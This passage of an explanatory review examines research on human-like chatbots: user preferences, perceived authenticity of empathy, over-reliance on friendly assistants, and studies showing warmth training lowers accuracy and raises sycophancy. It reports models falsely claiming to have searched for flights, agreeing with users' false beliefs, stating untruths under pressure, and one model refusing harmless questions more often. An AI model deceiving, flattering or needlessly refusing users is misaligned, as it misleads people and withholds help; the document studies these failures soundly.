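Many of the models in the examples date from 2023, including GPT-3.5, the first Claude and Dolly, a small open model that answered a question about its age with "i am 30 years old". Users rejected Dolly's answer three years ago, but that is weak evidence that they would reject a friendly sentence from a current model that also answers the question well.

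*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), a newer study, asked 100 people to compare AI answers with real answers from an online platform and judge both which seemed more human and which they preferred. They judged the AI's unadjusted answers less human in 93.3 per cent of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4 per cent. A method called OMRA, designed to bring AI answers closer to what real users engage with, produced answers that seemed more human than the real ones in 31.1 per cent of comparisons and were preferred in 67.4 per cent. People evidently can prefer an answer that sounds less human, but the more human-sounding AI answers did at least as well. Participants answered both questions on the same screen, so the first may have influenced the second. They also judged whether a person had written the text, which is different from judging whether it was chatty.

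These studies all record choices, whereas *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) asks people who have just used a chatbot whether they would like one that is more human-like or less human-like.

### Training a chatbot to drop the pleasantries

When people choose between answers from different models, their choices reflect quality as well as tone. A better test would change only the tone of a single model. Cheng and colleagues came closer to this with DumT, a training method that uses HumT to make a model sound less human. They started from Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and collected 500 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer also had the lower HumT score. They then applied direct preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to write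 the other.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of Llama 3 on 500 pairs chosen at random, regardless of tone. DumT produced lower HumT scores than either this copy or the original model. The second copy also sounded less human than the original, which suggests that ordinary training on people's preferences makes models sound slightly less human.

The researchers next showed American participants pairs of answers from DumT and the original model. They used 500 prompts for which DumT's answer was clearly less human-like, and three people judged each pair. DumT won 40 per cent of the prompts (about 200) and the original won 36 per cent (about 180). The difference was not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. The result supports the claim that a model can drop its pleasantries without losing users' favour,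 but it does not show that users prefer the plainer version.

Even the small lead may have nothing to do with tone. Unlike the original model, DumT had extra training on answers that people preferred. The researchers could have separated the benefit of a plainer tone from the benefit of learning from better answers by comparing DumT with the randomly trained copy.

Participants' comments help explain the near tie. Some liked the original because it was "friendly" and "engaging", while others found DumT "less wordy" and "more to the point". Replying to a parent who wanted to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, the original model began by saying it was sorry, and a participant objected that AIs "do not feel things". Another complained of "bestie vibes" in an explanation of why the sky is blue.

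The model still made false claims in a plainer tone. When a user asked for the cheapest flight from Rome to Vienna, DumT claimed to have searched and gave a fare, although Llama 3 cannot search for flights by itself. A participant preferred this answer because it was shorter. To satisfy the honesty argument, developers would have to remove false claims about what the chatbot has done as well as what it feels.

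RewardBench tests whether a model favours the better of two answers. DumT scored 70 per cent overall, against 65 for the original model and 68 for the randomly trained copy, but it did worse than both on harmless questions that sound dangerous. There, it favoured a helpful answer over a refusal in only 49 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent for each of the others. Cheng and colleagues also warn that parts of the benchmark reward style. In one set of mathematics problems, the word "I" appears in 94 per cent of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model can score well there just by avoiding it.

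Cheng and colleagues also tried the easier method of asking for a plainer chatbot in the instructions. Participants disliked the results, which often seemed "mechanical" or "robotic", so people who dislike gushing apparently don't want stilted prose either.

### When a health chatbot says it understands

Seitz (2024), in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, tested the honesty complaint more directly by asking people whether a chatbot's empathy seemed fake. In the first of three experiments, 355 people (average age 26) imagined having chest pain that spread to their arms and described it to a scripted chatbot. The chatbot asked everyone the same questions and suggested the same possible causes, with muscle tension as the most likely and a heart attack as the least likely.

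The versions differed only in a few added sentences. One claimed to understand or empathise ("I can well understand your concerns"), another expressed sympathy ("I am sorry to hear that"), a third promised to do its best to help, and a fourth added nothing. Seitz did not try to separate cognitive from affective empathy, because a short written message can rarely express one without suggesting the other.

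In the second experiment, 345 people used the same chatbots, which now had a name, Jan, and a photograph of a male doctor. In the third, 361 people watched a recording of a patient having almost the same conversation with a human doctor who was typing. The table gives the average ratings.

| Added sentences | Unnamed chatbot: warmth | Unnamed chatbot: authenticity | Jan: warmth | Jan: authenticity | Human doctor: warmth | Human doctor: authenticity |
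|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 | 5.45 | 4.57 | 4.97 | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| Offer of help | 4.78 | 4.90 | 5.03 | 4.82 | 5.54 | 5.02 |
| Claim to understand | 4.91 | 4.42 | 5.06 | 4.19 | 5.59 | 5.20 |
| Sympathy | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.96 | 4.22 | 5.71 | 4.96 |

Every kind of added sentence made every speaker seem warmer. Claims to understand and expressions of sympathy, such as "I am sorry to hear that", also made both chatbots seem markedly less authentic, but did not significantly reduce how authentic the human doctor seemed. This is evidence against the idea that people find such phrases empty no matter who says them.

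The comparison with the doctor is imperfect because people used the chatbots themselves but only watched the doctor, who also replied more slowly and gave a single diagnosis. Seitz also excluded 61 people who thought the doctor was a chatbot. If stock phrases made them think so, the exclusions removed some of the people most likely to find the doctor inauthentic.

Offers of help reduced authenticity less, lowering the unnamed chatbot's by about half a point and having no significant effect on Jan's. Seitz therefore recommends that health chatbots show care through practical support. Maya's offer to practise the student's first lines would fit that advice better than its expression of sadness.

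Jan's name and photograph had a similarly mixed effect. Averaged over all versions, Jan seemed warmer than the unnamed chatbot (4.90 against 4.72) but less authentic (4.54 against 4.82). Seitz was comparing two separate experiments, so participants weren't randomly assigned to Jan or the unnamed chatbot. In Tsai and Chuan's experiment with an energy-drink chatbot, a name and a cartoon face lowered warmth. The picture of a doctor may have suited Jan's task better.

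Seitz also asked how much people would trust the chatbot and whether they would use it. In the first experiment, the claim to understand raised warmth by 0.68 points. Each point of warmth went with 0.36 points more trust, and each point of trust with 0.87 points more intention to use the chatbot, so the estimated gain in intention through warmth was 0.68 × 0.36 × 0.87, or about 0.21 points. The claim also lowered authenticity by 1.02 points, and each point of authenticity went with 0.28 points more trust, so the estimated loss in intention through authenticity was 1.02 × 0.28 × 0.87, or about 0.25 points. The gain and loss nearly cancel, and none of the added sentences had a significant overall effect on trust or intention.

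The third experiment gives a reason to doubt this explanation. The added sentences made the human doctor seem warmer and no less authentic, so they should have increased trust in the doctor, but overall they had no significant effect on that trust either. Seitz could randomly assign the sentences but not people's impressions of warmth and authenticity, and people who already trusted a chatbot may have rated it as both warmer and more authentic. The drop in authenticity is therefore better established than its effect on trust.

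### Older adults and a talking companion

Empathy is secondary to the diagnosis in a health chatbot, but a companion chatbot has little else to offer. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports a study that seems to show that people don't want even a companion chatbot to be as human as possible. Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design had 140 people aged 60 to 89 talk with Ami Chat, a voice chatbot that runs on a large language model, and published the results in *Innovation in Aging* as *Factors influencing older adults' intention to use social chatbots*.

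Participants were more willing to use Ami Chat when it seemed authentic, meaning genuine and responsive, and when talking to it felt like talking to a friend. Those who found it more human-like were less willing to use it. According to Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*, factors such as ease of use and health explained 26 per cent of the variation in people's intentions to use the chatbot. Human-likeness, authenticity and closeness together explained a further 27 per cent.

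Asia Research News also reports that the negative link with human-likeness held once the researchers had accounted for how close the conversation felt, which the headline in Asian Scientist leaves out. Among people who felt equally close to Ami Chat, those who saw it as more human were less keen to use it. Across the whole group, people who saw it as more human could still have been keener to use it, if they also tended to feel closer to it.

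A smaller study by the same team, *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), shows how this could happen. In it, 32 people talked with Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. In the statistical model predicting intention to use Ami Chat, the coefficient was 1.30 for the closeness of the interaction and −0.65 for human-likeness. If these coefficients are standardised, the model contained no other predictors, and closeness and human-likeness correlated at 0.8, the simple correlation between human-likeness and intention would be −0.65 + 0.8 × 1.30, or about +0.39. In that case, people who found Ami Chat more human would have been more willing to use it overall, despite the negative coefficient.

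Both studies gave every participant the same chatbot, Ami Chat, which appears as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman and replies in short, colloquial phrases. The companion that appealed to participants therefore had many human-like cues, and the results cannot show that removing any of them would help. Rüth and colleagues varied the names and pictures of companion chatbots and found no such penalty for the human versions. The Singapore team also measured only intentions after a single session, and now plans to follow older people as they use the chatbot at home.

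### Whether authenticity depends on the machine or the user

A chatbot can seem authentic to these older adults without having any feelings, which suggests a reply to the honesty argument. *Faking It Right*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna (Geld, 2024), distinguishes two senses of authenticity. Ontological authenticity concerns what the machine is, and in particular whether it really has the emotions or intelligence it displays. Pragmatic authenticity concerns whether its behaviour seems genuine and appropriate to the user in context. A painting is authentic in something like the first sense if Picasso really painted it, and a replica uniform at a battle re-enactment is authentic in something like the second if it looks right.

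Geld argues that designers should aim for the second kind. They cannot give a chatbot real feelings and perhaps should not try, but they can design conversations in which people feel understood and supported. On this view, Maya's sympathy is authentic if it suits the situation and the student experiences it as genuine.

To test part of this idea, Geld had 23 students and academics in Zagreb and Vienna ask ChatGPT-4o's voice mode for advice about health, relationships and work, then rate how human-like and how authentic it seemed. The two ratings correlated at 0.67, so people who found the voice more human generally also found it more authentic, whereas critics of human-like chatbots would predict the opposite.

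This pilot study provides only thin evidence. With 23 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.8. Everyone used the same chatbot, so the study compares users' impressions and cannot show what adding or removing a cue would do. The human-likeness score also included how much people liked the chatbot. Of the score's three parts, liking was the most strongly linked to authenticity (0.70), so a good general impression could have raised both ratings.

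The authenticity scale is also weak. People rated the chatbot between pairs of opposites such as "truthful" and "deceptive". Their answers to the five items correlated weakly, with a reliability of 0.38 out of 1. Geld dropped the worst item, but that raised the reliability only to 0.61. Two of the remaining four items measured whether the chatbot seemed consistent and coherent, which a competent but obviously insincere chatbot could be. Seitz asked whether the chatbot seemed to be faking its identity or its behaviour to please people, so the two studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things.

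Even a solid correlation would not refute the honesty argument, because a false claim to feel sad is still false when the listener finds it comforting. Evidence for the pragmatic view can show at most that such claims please people.

Seitz's experiments suggest that users often find expressions of feeling inauthentic from a chatbot, even when they accept the same sentences from a doctor. They seem to judge a chatbot's manner partly by what they think a machine can do, much as some people find slang from a chatbot forced. Perceived authenticity is part of the user's experience, so even designers who care only about that experience have a reason to cut "I'm so sad you're losing sleep", though much less reason to cut the greeting or the offer of help.

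## The view that human-like cues lead people to accept wrong answers

Suppose the nervous student asks whether she can take a friend's sedative before her talk, and Maya wrongly says it is safe. The student may be less likely to check the answer because Maya has been kind. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues accept that human-like features often do no harm, but warn that people may form emotional connections to a human-like system and then over-rely on it in ways that harm their privacy and autonomy. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) extends this concern to emotional support, relationship advice and companionship, where a bad answer can be harder to recognise than a wrong date or sum.

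People can't check most of what a chatbot tells them, so they judge it partly by its manner. This is often reasonable with a friend, who usually means well and would be embarrassed to be caught giving bad advice. A chatbot can produce the same friendly sentences whether its answer is right or wrong. *Personality over Precision* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people trusted human-like chatbots more and forgave their errors more readily. It also cites a study in which a conversational interface that explained an AI system's output increased people's trust and their reliance on the system when it was wrong. But the paper describes the path from human-likeness through trust to excessive trust as unknown.

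Making a chatbot friendly could lead to more false beliefs in two ways. Users could become less critical and accept a larger share of its wrong answers, or the chatbot could become less accurate and give more wrong answers. If both happen, the effects multiply. In the invented example of 100 questions, both chatbots gave 20 wrong answers, and users accepted 20 per cent of them from the plain chatbot and 60 per cent from Maya. The table also includes a case in which making a chatbot warm raises the number of wrong answers from 20 to 27.

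| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 questions | Chatbot is wrong 20 times | Chatbot is wrong 27 times |
|---|---|---|
| Critical users (accept 20 per cent) | 4 | about 5 |
| Trusting users (accept 60 per cent) | 12 | about 16 |

Adding a name and a portrait to the screen leaves the model unchanged, so it can only harm the user's judgement. Retraining or instructing the model to be warm may also change its answers. These risks need different remedies, since a fact-checking button helps users but does not make the model more accurate.

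### Believing a chatty assistant that is wrong

*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026, *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*) tested whether a conversational manner makes people trust false information, in an experiment with 477 participants. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the researchers told participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received an answer containing misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

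The researchers randomly assigned each person to a more or a less conversational version of the assistant. They also assigned each person to one of four arrangements for checking the answer:

- no means of checking it
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that people could click to see whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which people had to click before they could continue

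People who used the more conversational version trusted it more and were more likely to find its false information credible. Liao and Sundar explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. This assumption normally gives people a reason to discount a machine's advice. In Liao and Sundar's explanation, a conversational assistant brings the assumption to mind less often, so people become less guarded.

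The experiment gives good evidence that the conversational manner caused the extra trust, because the researchers assigned people to each version at random and registered their plan in advance. It is less certain why the manner had this effect. In an earlier conference abstract about the same 477 people, Liao and Sundar attributed the extra trust to a "social presence heuristic" instead. Both explanations could be true, since people who feel they are with another person may stop thinking about the limits of machines. But the researchers could assign only the assistant's manner, not the thoughts it prompted. Seitz faced the same difficulty in linking authenticity to trust. Sundar also points out that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question. Some of the extra trust may therefore come from apparent relevance, which a chatbot could achieve without seeming human.

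With about 240 people in each group, a difference of only a quarter of a standard deviation would usually be statistically significant, so the result doesn't mean that most users of the chatty version believed ginger treats cancer. Participants also judged the information without having to act on it. Someone might find the ginger claim slightly more plausible from a friendly assistant and still choose chemotherapy. The experiment shows that people gave more credit to wrong answers, which is a large part of over-reliance, but it did not observe a harmful decision. Because the assistant always gave false information, the experiment also can't show whether users became less discerning or more trusting of all advice, good or bad.

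In contrast, expressing sympathy or claiming to understand did not increase trust in Seitz's health chatbot overall. The two results are compatible if a conversational style makes a chatbot seem less mechanical while explicitly claiming to feel something reminds people that it is a machine. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of cue using the same false answers.

The checking tools reduced trust only among people who clicked a button, and the warning icon alone did not reduce it. When clicking was optional, nearly half of people clicked, and those who checked were less likely to accept the false claims.

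The compulsory button is the fairer test of what checking does, because people who choose to check may already be more sceptical. Ordinary users may also check less often than these participants, who knew they were testing a new product, had only one answer to think about and could check it with a click. Because every answer was wrong, a button that made people doubt everything would have looked as successful as one that helped them tell true from false. A better test would mix right and wrong answers and count how many of each people accept after checking.

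A survey about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa suggests that pleasant cues may also make people less worried about security. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports that Andrew Chen and his team analysed answers from 277 users. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness had no direct link to perceived risk once the analysis accounted for enjoyment.

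Chen interprets this as feeling displacing thought, since users who are comfortable with a device stop examining the technology behind it. But the team did not assign people to different voices, and owners who are already content may rate their assistant as more human, more enjoyable and safer. The survey also recorded perceptions and intentions, and users may be right to think their assistant is fairly safe. It supports the idea that enjoyment and caution conflict, but does not show that anyone accepted a wrong answer. Experiments that record people's decisions and checking have had more mixed results. One used a trust game, in which players decide how much to entrust to a partner, and found no overall effect of human-like design.

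### Training a model to be warm

The second danger does not depend on users' gullibility. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models to be warm and measured how often each became wrong. The models were Llama-8b and Llama-70b from Meta, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study appeared in *Nature* and proceeded as follows:

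1. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats that users had with ChatGPT. They balanced the sample across factual, creative, technical and other kinds of request.
2. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with empathy, informal language, words such as "we" and validation of the user. They instructed it to keep the meaning and the facts exactly the same.
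3. They trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning.
4. They put the same questions to the original and the warm version of each model and had GPT-4o mark the answers, after checking a sample of its marks against human judgements.

The warm versions scored higher on SocioT, a measure of warmth that Cheng and colleagues built from GPT-2, and human raters also found them warmer. The warm versions gave more wrong answers on all four tests.

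| Test | Subject | Rise in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The original models were wrong on between 4 and 35 per cent of questions, depending on the test, so the number of errors grew by about 60 per cent on average. The paper's abstract gives a much larger rise of 10 to 30 points. The average reaches that range only when the question also expresses sadness or a false belief, and even then it is close to 12 points, so the top of the range can only describe particular models in particular conditions. For an ordinary question, 7 points is the better figure.

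The errors were often failures to contradict the user. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work, gives the example of someone who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject this as a hoax, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question. When it expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original versions grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no clear difference, while admiration or deference towards it shrank the gap to 5.2 points. So the harm was greatest for sad users, who are also among the people most likely to want a warm chatbot.

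In another set of questions, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with such suggestions sycophancy. The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. But it was also about 7 points higher when the user suggested no answer, so greater sycophancy accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points. When the user expressed both a false belief and an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

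Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate warmth with evasion from human writing. People who want to preserve a relationship often soften the truth or avoid contradicting each other, so warm phrases and evasive answers tend to occur together. Training a model to use warm phrases may therefore also make it more evasive. But the warm replies also contained validating language, and a model that learns to affirm users' feelings may also start to affirm their factual claims. The experiment cannot show whether a greeting or an informal tone would have the same effect without the validation.

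People took part in these tests only to rate warmth and check the marking, so the results show how often the models were wrong but not how often users would believe them. A seven-point rise in errors would still mislead more people, even if users were no more inclined to believe the models than before.

### Whether warmth or retraining causes the errors

Retraining can damage a model whatever the style of the new examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877), and shorter answers contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

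In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the larger models on the same ShareGPT replies, rewritten in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of comparisons. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported this check for only two models. The *Nature* version added GPT-4o, but its cold version was trained with a gentler setting than its warm one, so the two are less directly comparable.

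The researchers also gave three models written instructions to be warm, without retraining them. Accuracy fell again, but by less than it had after retraining, and less consistently. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the largest losses were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. Damage from retraining cannot explain these losses, because the instructions did not change the models themselves.

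Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, nevertheless blame the training material for much of the harm. They argue that researchers also need to train a model on the same conversations without rewriting them, to separate the effect of a warm tone from that of the training material. The cold training did not provide this comparison, because it also changed the style of the replies. Shi and colleagues rebuilt the ShareGPT collection on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows how many points of accuracy the three models lost on average.

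| Test | Original replies | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 7 | 6 |
| TriviaQA | 7 | 7 |
| MedQA | 5 | 5 |

Training on the original replies lowered test scores about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between long, casual chats and short factual tests causes much of the drop. Their comparison seriously challenges the claim that warmth explains all seven points of the earlier result.

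The experiment by Shi and colleagues does not settle the matter for larger models. It used models with about 8 billion parameters and trained them on nearly ten times as many conversations as the *Nature* study, and both the smaller size and the extra training could increase the damage from retraining. In the *Nature* study, only the smallest model lost general knowledge, and the researchers did not include it in the cold training. Ibrahim and colleagues also had their models write free-text answers, whereas Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA, which give a warm model little chance to hedge or soften a correction. An experiment that trained the same large models on warm, cold and original replies, and tested them with free-text answers, would come closer to separating the causes.

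Shi and colleagues also found that instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, can make it less accurate. When told to be warm at all times, GPT-4o-mini answered 62 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, down from 73. The same instruction lowered Llama's score in medical reasoning from 43 to 22 per cent but raised its score in mathematics from 39 to 65. Shi and colleagues think the long instruction may have helped Llama to reason in steps. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided most of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and produced the model's best score in general knowledge.

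### Being warm without being wrong

If the mismatch in the training material is the main problem, training on better material should make a model warm with little loss of accuracy. Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, including medical questions, mathematics and requests for emotional support, and had GPT-4o answer them all warmly. After training on these answers, none of the three models lost more than 3 points on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA.

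This is encouraging, but the models had practised on questions much like those in the tests, which could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth. The researchers did not train a neutral version on the same examples for comparison. The models may also have stayed accurate partly because the new training changed them less than the ShareGPT training had. On a test of replies to people seeking counselling, scored out of 5, the new training raised Llama's score by 0.14 points, compared with 0.81 for the ShareGPT training. The newly trained models still scored as more empathetic than the originals in nearly every comparison on other automatic measures, so they had gained some warmth.

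The new warm training reduced the models' honesty more than their knowledge. One of the tests, MASK, first establishes what a model treats as true and then pressures it to state something else. After the training, honesty scores on this test fell by 23 points for Llama, 13 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen. When the researchers instead matched the tone to the task, using a firm tone for questions where a model is prone to agree and a warm one for emotional support, Qwen's honesty score rose by 20 points, while Llama's and DeepSeek's still fell, by 8 and 6. Each of these models resisted the user's opinion in fewer than 10 per cent of the sycophancy questions. A model can evidently have the right answer and still not give it when the user wants a different one.

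Sycophancy has also affected a very widely used product. In 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered and agreed with people too much. The company later explained that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had worried about the change in tone, but the company had not explicitly tested for sycophancy. Asking people which version they prefer is therefore a poor way to detect sycophancy, because agreement is part of what they enjoy.

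Later that year OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", adding small touches such as "Good question". According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company announced that its internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. The announcement included no figures. The result is plausible because adding a few friendly phrases is a much smaller change than rewriting every reply to include empathy and validation.

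*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models for sycophancy and coldness separately. In each of its 500 scenarios, a language model plays a user who sends the chatbot five messages, often pressing for a particular answer. Another model judges whether the chatbot gave in and whether it acknowledged the user's feelings. For example, if a user believes that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it, a good reply is kind about the humiliation but maintains that the earth is round.

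With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in between 26 per cent (Grok 4.6) and 64 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the scenarios designed to test for it. Nearly all of these failures came after the chatbot's first reply, so single-question tests like those in the *Nature* study would miss many of them. Instructing Gemini to put accuracy first reduced its rate to 7 per cent but also made it cold. In the scenarios about feelings, its failures to respond properly to what the user had shared rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent.

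Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a balanced instruction and tried it on four models. It told the models to hold their position under pressure and also to recognise what the user had disclosed.

| Model | Sycophantic with ordinary instructions (per cent) | Sycophantic with balanced instructions (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 24.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 | 18.7 |
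| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4 | 8.2 |

None of the four models became colder, and each failed to respond properly to the user's feelings in at most 2 of 110 scenarios. A current model can therefore become much less sycophantic without losing its sympathy. But the researchers tuned the instruction by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also counted a model as supportive if it responded accurately to what the user had shared, which is a narrower kind of warmth than the one conveyed by Maya's name, jokes and invented schooldays. Some conflict between the two aims remained, since the instruction to put accuracy first produced 5 to 18 points less sycophancy than the balanced one.

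## The view that the effects depend on the user and the culture

Some people think the effect of a name, an emoji or a joke depends on who is reading, in which country and for what purpose. They reject the assumption, common among both supporters and critics of human-like cues, that a cue has one typical effect, and so they consider no cue good or dangerous in itself. Maya's "Ugh" might put one student at ease and seem rude to another, and it suits a question about nerves better than a question about sedatives. *Mind the Style* (2026) treats a chatbot's manner as a design choice whose effects depend on the demands of the task and the expectations of the user. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, likewise argue that trust in AI varies across systems, people and contexts.

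If the effects depend on the user and the culture, a company cannot assume that a persona tested in California will work in Cairo, and a regulator who restricts a cue everywhere would protect some users but take something useful from others. The main evidence comes from *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), in which 3,500 people in ten countries talked with a chatbot in their own languages. Most earlier experiments could not test the idea because their participants came from rich Western countries.

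### What people in ten countries noticed

The first of their two studies had 1,100 participants: 200 in the United States and 100 each in Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. Each person chatted for four or five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday matters such as food. The researchers told participants they were talking to an AI and instructed the chatbot not to claim a body, emotions or other human traits.

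Even so, almost 68 per cent of participants rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely human-like, while 25 per cent rated it as machine-like. About 78 per cent rated it as empathetic and 75 per cent as conscious. More than three-quarters said they would prefer an AI that was more human-like than the one they had just used.

Participants then described in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not. The table shows how many mentioned each aspect.

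| Aspect | Share of participants (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Flow of the conversation | 32.1 |
| Understanding the user's perspective | 24.4 |
| Speed of response | 22.5 |
| Authenticity | 18.4 |
| Intelligence | 8.8 |
| Empathy | 5.5 |
| Warmth, consciousness, morality or a soul | under 0.5 each |

Three-quarters of people called the chatbot conscious when asked about it in a questionnaire, but almost nobody mentioned consciousness unprompted. Rating scales can evidently produce opinions that people would not otherwise have expressed.

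The answers also suggest that people who ask for a more "human-like" AI may simply want one that keeps a conversation flowing and grasps the point, rather than one that has a portrait or claims to be sad. This would reconcile their stated preference with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people slightly favour less human-sounding replies when they choose between them, since a single reply shows little of how a conversation flows.

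The percentages are rough. A language model sorted the answers into 38 categories, and when two of the researchers sorted a sample of 100, they often disagreed. Their average agreement was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A remark such as "it got how I felt" could count as perspective-taking, empathy or warmth, so the tiny figure for warmth may partly reflect the sorting. The categories also combine praise with complaints. A complaint that the replies were suspiciously fast counts under speed, and a complaint that they were scripted could count under authenticity. The chatbot could not claim feelings, so participants had no such claims to comment on.

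The average rating of human-likeness was 3.98 out of 5 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. But the researchers formed the two groups after seeing the averages, which makes the gap look as large as possible. People in some countries also use the top of a rating scale more freely than people in others, whatever the question.

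Cultural distance from the United States, a measure of how much a country's values and habits differ from American ones, correlated with human-likeness at 0.52, but with only ten countries the correlation was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.127). Men and women gave similar ratings, as did heavy and light users of AI. Ratings rose with age until about the late forties and then fell.

### Making the same chatbot more human-like

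In the second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested the effects of human-like cues. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of GPT-4o, which combined two sets of cues.

One set of cues concerned presentation. The chatbot had a human emoji as its picture and a local name ("Alex" in English), wrote informally with emojis, and varied the length and speed of its replies as a person would. Without these cues, it had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral tone. The other set concerned sociability. The chatbot showed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. Without these cues, it kept to facts and the task.

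| Version | Human presentation | Sociability | Rise in human-likeness (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | No | – |
| Presentation only | Yes | No | 0.204 |
| Sociability only | No | Yes | 0.181 |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 0.386 |

The two sets of cues worked about equally well, and their effects added up. The combined version scored 0.386 points higher than the plain version, about a third of a standard deviation. It also scored higher on most of the other traits the researchers measured, but not on intelligence, competence or consciousness.

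People sent more messages to the combined version than to the plain one (*d* = 0.25), but this is weak evidence that they were more absorbed. The researchers found that users wrote more because the chatbot did, and a chatbot that keeps asking questions will get more answers. The conversation also had to end after about five minutes, so people could not show interest by talking for longer or coming back the next day.

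### The trust game

The researchers measured trust by behaviour, using an economic game. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot could then return some of them. For example, if a participant sent 40 points, the chatbot received 120. If it returned half, the participant ended up with 120 points, the 60 they had kept plus the 60 returned. If it returned nothing, they ended up with 60. Participants gained from sending points only if the chatbot returned more than they had sent, so the researchers used the number sent as the measure of trust.

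Participants entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like version as to the plain one (*d* = 0.002). Their self-reported trust, including their belief that the chatbot's information was correct, did not rise significantly overall either.

A study with too few people can miss a real effect, so finding no significant difference does not by itself show that there is none. To address this, researchers can use an equivalence test, in which they choose the smallest effect that would matter, say a *d* of 0.2, and check whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Here each group had about 600 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.1 around the result. The true effect on entrusted points, averaged over the six countries, therefore probably lies between −0.1 and +0.1, which rules out even a conventionally small effect.

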